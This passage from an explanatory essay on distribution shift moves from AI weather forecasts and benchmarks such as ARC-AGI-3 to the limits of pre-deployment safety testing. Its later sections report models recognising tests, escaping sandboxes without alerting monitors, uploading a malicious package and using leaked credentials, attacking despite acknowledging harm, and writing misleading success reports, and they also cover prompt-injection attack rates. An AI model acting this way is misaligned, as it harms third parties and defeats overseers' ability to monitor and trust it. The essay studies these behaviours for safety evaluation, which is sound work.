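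A later comparison, *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found that HRES tended to do best when the score covered only observed records, while the AI models generally did better when it also covered false alarms. The models differed mainly in how often they predicted extremes, not in how well they distinguished record days from other days. A statistical correction can remove errors in how often a model predicts extremes. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied such a correction to every model and found that AI forecasts were then the most informative in most settings, including at record thresholds. But the correction used the same observations as the evaluation, so the result shows how much information the forecasts contain, not how accurate a corrected forecast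 of future records would be.

Newer AI systems produce an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts, instead of a single average. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared two of them with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, but the AI systems still gave better probabilities of a record. The results were mixed against ERA5. The AI systems did better again against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, although about half of the records were still hotter than all their forecasts.

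Van Velthoven and colleagues found that, with ERA5 as the reference, four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one on heat and cold records at almost every lead time and margin beyond the record. The results for wind were mixed. Much of the advantage on heat came from giving lower probabilities to records that did not happen. For heat more than two local standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's two-day forecasts scored 60.9% better than the physics-based ensemble's over all cases, but 17.9% worse on the 28 cases where such heat occurred. For cold, the AI ensembles did better even on the cases where the extremes occurred.

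The original study therefore does not establish that AI forecasts fail in general beyond past records, although its finding for wind has held up better than its finding for temperature. A local record is also a doubtful example of an input outside the support of P, because the model's input is the state of the atmosphere before the record, which may not be unusual, and its training data cover the whole globe. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that conditions that are new in one place may resemble conditions from elsewhere in the training data. Zhang and colleagues mention a possible example, the unprecedented 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which GraphCast predicted well.

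### Transfer in biology

In biology, the usual test data often fail to show whether a model will work elsewhere. O'Shea-Wheller and Murray argue in *Deep learning in biology faces a transferability crisis* (PLOS Biology, 2026) that misleading claims of transferability are hindering reliable evaluation. They mainly discuss vision models for tasks such as recognising species and reading medical images. Researchers usually compare these models by their error rates on an unseen subset of the data. If that subset comes from the same source as the training data, a model's error rate on it is an estimate of R_P(h), however many species or diseases the subset covers.

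The choice of score can also hide a failure to transfer. *Critical evaluation of drug response prediction models with DrEval* tested models that predict how cancer cells respond to drugs. Some drugs have much stronger effects than others on most cells, so a model can score well by learning each drug's average effect. Before correcting for such averages, accuracy seemed to fall only slightly when the cells came from a tissue absent from training. After the correction, the correlation between one model's predictions and the true responses was 0.43 on new cells from familiar tissues and 0.29 on cells from a new tissue.

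*Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* points out that "out of distribution" covers several different tests in virtual cell modelling. A model may have to predict the effect of a new treatment on a familiar cell type, or of a familiar treatment on a new cell type. Success on one does not imply success on the other, so a combined score can be misleading.

### What counts as new for a language model

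The term is even less clear for large language models. Their developers train them on text from much of the internet, and often on practice tasks as well, but seldom disclose the full contents. Outsiders therefore do not know P. A question can be new to a model in several ways:

- Its exact wording was absent from training, but many similar questions were present.
- It concerns events after the developer collected the training data.
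- It combines familiar steps in an unfamiliar order.
- It belongs to a type of task that was absent from training.

The definition of support does not settle which of these should count. A broad enough mixture might give almost any short text positive probability, which would put nearly every question in the support. But the bound for mixtures gives almost no guarantee when the probability under P is tiny. P also differs between models. A benchmark that was unfamiliar when it was published may influence the training of later models, even if its test questions stay secret.

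### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that its designers built to be unfamiliar. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions, in which the model has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March 2026 that people had solved all 135 environments, while every frontier model scored below 1%. Scores rose quickly over the following months:

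| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard set-up | Set-up that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | March | 0.37% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize) reports the figures for GPT-6 Astra, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the 100% for its successor.

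These percentages measure how efficiently a model completes levels, not the share of games it solves. The score for each level is the ratio of the number of actions a skilled first-time player needs to the number the model needs, squared and capped at 100%. A model that takes twice as many actions as the player gets 25%, so a large rise in the score can partly reflect models using fewer actions on levels they could already solve.

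A model's score also depends on its set-up. The standard set-up keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward, while the adapted one preserves its reasoning between actions. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3% by changing two settings of this kind, without retraining the model. Some of the early failures were therefore due to lost information, not an inability to handle new games. By contrast, software tailored to one game may not help with others. In a test described in The Decoder's March report, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with software built by hand for it, but 0% on an unfamiliar one.

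Some of the later gains may have come from training on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 had become public. On Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did very well on a puzzle with common mechanics but worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. These results are consistent with training on similar games, but they do not show what data Anthropic used.

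ARC Prize gives more weight to general reasoning in its analysis of GPT-6 Astra. The model described unfamiliar games with compact logical rules and used them to track the game and plan its actions. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The games also provide feedback after every action, so a model can learn about Q during the test. In this respect, ARC-AGI-3 is more like the online setting, where guarantees are possible, than like a classifier labelling indoor photographs without seeing a correct label.

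### Rediscovering a training method

A test by the research group Epoch AI gave a much less favourable result. The group asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better method for the later stages of training a language model (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

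GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% without counting how much its method slowed training. Its improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 found no useful improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can produce a better score by chance, and wrote reports that gave a misleading impression of success.

Novelty does not fully explain this failure, because newer models that had probably seen the paper in training, including GPT-6 Astra, also fell short of the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks. The test covers only one invention, and its two main models are older than the one that reached 100% on ARC-AGI-3. Its experiments are slow and noisy, whereas a game responds immediately to every action. The two results are therefore compatible, and they show that success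 on one unfamiliar task is weak evidence of success on another.

### Two explanations for success without a bound

When a model succeeds under an apparent distribution shift, the shift may have been smaller than it looked. For example, the training data may have included similar weather elsewhere, or similar games. Or the shift may have been large, but the model's inductive bias happened to fit the task.

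One way to distinguish these explanations is to remove the suspected similar examples from the training data and retrain the model. If accuracy under Q falls sharply, the model depended on those examples. Wessel and colleagues suggest doing this with extreme weather. Zhang and colleagues cite such an experiment, in which an AI model forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included such events. For most commercial language models, only the developer can run the experiment, because nobody else has the training data.

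Another way to test whether the learner's bias matters is to keep the data fixed and change the learner. If P covers the test inputs well, learners that are equally accurate under P should also perform similarly under Q. If the bias matters, their performance under Q may differ widely. Mészáros and colleagues found such differences among networks trained on strings of a's and b's when they gave them prompts that broke the order rule.

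New tests can help when retraining is impossible. They should keep a benchmark's format but change its rules, as the less familiar puzzle in Witness did. Gillenwater and Greene (2026), in *Generalization of biological foundation models requires prospective validation across contexts*, propose that model builders publish predictions before they learn the experimental results. This rules out training on the answers, though not on closely related experiments.

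The evidence on ARC-AGI-3 is inconclusive. The Witness result suggests that familiarity with similar games explains some of Opus 5's gain, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much it contributed to the later scores.

The two explanations can overlap, because a suitable representation can make a large shift small. The features sin x and cos x did this for the network of Aguilar and colleagues. A test on a task that does not suit the representation, like the polynomial in that case, would reveal that accuracy depends on the representation.

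## What testing before deployment can guarantee

Let P be the distribution of situations in which a developer tests an AI system for safety before release, and let Q be the distribution of situations the system meets in use. Suppose the developer draws 10,000 independent situations from P and the system fails in none of them. If its failure rate under P were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)^10,000, which is 5% when p is about 0.03%. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate under P is at most about 0.03%. Even if Q is the same as P, a system that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail about 30,000 times a day.

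The limit on the failure rate in use depends on the density ratio. If no situation is more than 100 times as probable in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most 100 × 0.03% = 3%. To lower that limit to 0.03%, the developer would need a million tests without a failure. If the ratio can exceed about 3,300, the limit from the original tests reaches 100%, and if the ratio is unbounded, no number of tests gives a limit.

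The calculation also requires independent tests. If the 10,000 tests are 100 rewordings of each of 100 scenarios, and the system treats all rewordings of a scenario alike, there are effectively only 100 tests and the limit is 3% even under P. The calculation also requires that the developer did not train the system on the tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

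### Inputs that people choose

Users decide what to ask, and attackers look for inputs that make the system fail. An attacker who finds a failing input too rare to appear in the tests can send it every time, which makes the failure rate for that attacker 100%.

The security startup Gray Swan tests models with indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, the probability of compromise across 15 attacks was 94.3% for the most vulnerable model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and 2.3% for the least vulnerable, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Even a low rate offers little protection against a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 2.3%, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

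Ordinary conversations can also drift away from what the tests covered. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports a warning from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually. A model that handles the first message well may respond badly by the fifth, so a test made up of single questions can miss the failure.

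### Systems that change their surroundings

An image classifier's answer usually has no effect on the next image it receives. An agent, a system that acts through software tools, partly determines its own later inputs, because actions such as deleting a file or sending a message change what it encounters next. One mistake can therefore lead it into situations that no test included.

If the 0.03% limit applies to single actions, a task of 1,000 actions can include at least one failure up to 30% of the time, by the union bound. This assumes that the limit holds for every action, which the tests no longer support once an earlier action has changed the surroundings. Testing whole tasks avoids this problem only if the tested tasks and their surroundings resemble those in use.

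### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, describes its recent findings on oversight in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

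Suppose 10,000 tests had the same proportion and produced no failures. In 400 of them, the model would not have considered that it was being tested. If it never considers this in use, only those 400 tests are relevant, and they give an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate. The density ratio gives the same bound, because such cases are 25 times as common in use and 25 × 0.03% = 0.75%. If the model recognised every test, none of the tests would be relevant and there would be no bound. Even the 0.75% bound assumes that the 400 tests otherwise resemble use, and that a model whose reasoning does not mention a test has not recognised one.

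The 96% figure shows that this test contained few examples of the model acting without suspecting that it was being tested. It does not show that the suspicion made the model behave better, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and can reach that conclusion without changing what it does. The figure also comes from one test, so it does not show how often the model has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If the model were just as suspicious there, suspicion would not distinguish testing from use.

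cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates how often a model recognises a test from how much this changes its behaviour. Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during its automated behavioural audits. In 43% of transcripts, the activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. But cheema argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, one cannot correct the test results for it.

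Better test results don't guarantee better behaviour in use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine a model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its sister model, Fable 5.2, also more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether earlier improvements on Mythos 5 came from training or from awareness of being tested. The same test results can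 fit either explanation, but only improvement from training gives a reason to expect it to continue in use.

### When a test reached real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of four incidents in which a model was told it was in a simulation without internet access but was mistakenly connected to the real internet. All four occurred in cybersecurity exercises where the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. They involved four models and seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

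In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's database. The model had created the opportunity for its next step, which a list of test inputs fixed in advance could not have covered.

Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic first accepted this as an explanation of the attacks, but later concluded that the model's reasoning was biased. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model individual pieces of the same evidence, without the preceding context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic also restarted the original run from various points, with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more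 often, but its behaviour changed little until the evidence was unambiguous.

Training may have contributed to the bias. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that assumes a simulation whenever it is unsure will usually be right in training. A model that checks carefully would reach the same conclusion in training. As with the two rules for labelling cats and dogs, the two models would differ only in situations that training did not include. Anthropic suggests this as a possible cause but did not find a definitive one.

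Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed such severe misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intends. None of them had included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. When Anthropic then built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models acted harmfully only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this exercise. Their rate in real use could be lower than 30% if they would stop when they believed people could be hurt. It could also be higher if the statement is only an excuse, or if suspicion of a test restrained them in the other 70% of runs.

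AISI studied a separate incident in its own tests, where internet access was deliberate. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence of alignment, because a model that behaves well only in tests would behave the same way.

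### How far the evidence can rule out misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes pervasive misalignment, which has a good chance of appearing in a broad set of tests, from context-dependent misalignment, which may appear only in situations the tests omit. The report argues that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely and that the expected harm from the context-dependent kind is low. It acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

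In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, not Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

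A safety argument based on limited capability is less sensitive to distribution shift than one based on good behaviour. If a model cannot carry out a catastrophic attack in any situation, its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs cannot cause one. In the total variation bound, this lowers M, the largest possible loss, and leaves the distance between P and Q unchanged. But developers also use tests to measure capability, and a model may hide abilities or fail to show them. The argument also weakens as models become more capable.

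Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that measuring a model's ability to evade an alignment assessment could in theory show how far to trust the assessment. The relevant abilities include recognising tests and controlling what appears in its written reasoning. If a model lacks these abilities, good test results are stronger evidence of alignment.

### Alignment training and correction

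Alignment training rewards intended behaviour on a finite set of examples, and developers rely on that behaviour extending to other situations. *You Are What You Eat* (Lehalleur et al., 2025) argues that this is not enough for assurance about widely deployed, generally capable systems. The paper's reason is that networks that do equally well in training can compute their answers in different ways, which standard tests may not reveal, a problem that resembles underspecification. It calls for a mathematical account of how patterns in the data shape a network's internal structure, and how that structure determines its behaviour on new inputs.

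Experiments show that the effects of alignment training can carry over to new tasks. Anthropic continued training a partly trained Mythos 5 with more environments that teach appropriate limits. Its average score for biased reasoning in separate simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 10 is worst, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Harmful behaviour can carry over too. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked a simulated company in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary models did. Training affects behaviour beyond its own examples, but no theorem determines how far the effect extends or in which direction.

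Many uses do not need such a theorem because people notice errors quickly and can undo them. If a writing assistant makes a mistake in 3% of letters and a user takes one minute to correct each mistake, corrections take less than two seconds per letter on average. Developers can measure errors after release and retrain the model to keep the average low, much as online learning limits total mistakes. But a low average gives no protection where a single error is catastrophic. It also gives less protection when millions of copies of the same model meet the same unfamiliar situation, because they may all make the same error before anyone can correct it.

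Developers can correct a failure only if they detect it, and detection has become harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow monitors to catch an agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to attempt an escape in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

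Reading the model's reasoning does not always help a monitor. In Anthropic's investigation, one monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the PyPI incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Caution on unfamiliar inputs

Another proposal is that a system should act cautiously when its situation differs from those in training. It could stop, ask a person, or choose a reversible action. This resembles abstention, but a deployed language model does not meet the conditions of the abstention theorems, such as access to the test inputs before answering any of them.

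The system first needs to recognise when an input is unfamiliar in a way that affects which action is right. Almost every long document is new in its exact wording, so a system that stopped at anything new would stop at nearly all of them. Training may not reveal which differences matter. Mythos 5 had evidence that it was on the real internet but interpreted that evidence as part of a familiar kind of exercise. An attacker can also disguise a harmful input as an ordinary one.

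The system also needs a safe action to fall back on. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. Stopping may be enough for an agent that edits files, but a driverless car on a motorway cannot safely stop in its lane.

Caution also has drawbacks on familiar tasks. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early environments that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. There was weak evidence that these environments made models lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so Anthropic released that one. It now thinks leaving out the environments was a mistake and no longer believes they were a particular cause of laziness.

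Anthropic has since expanded this training, including by making some ordinary tasks impossible and rewarding the model for stopping. In simulated coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to cross its sandbox boundary in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic has not confirmed the reason for the difference. The models learned this cautious behaviour from examples, so these results do not show that it will appear in situations unlike those examples.
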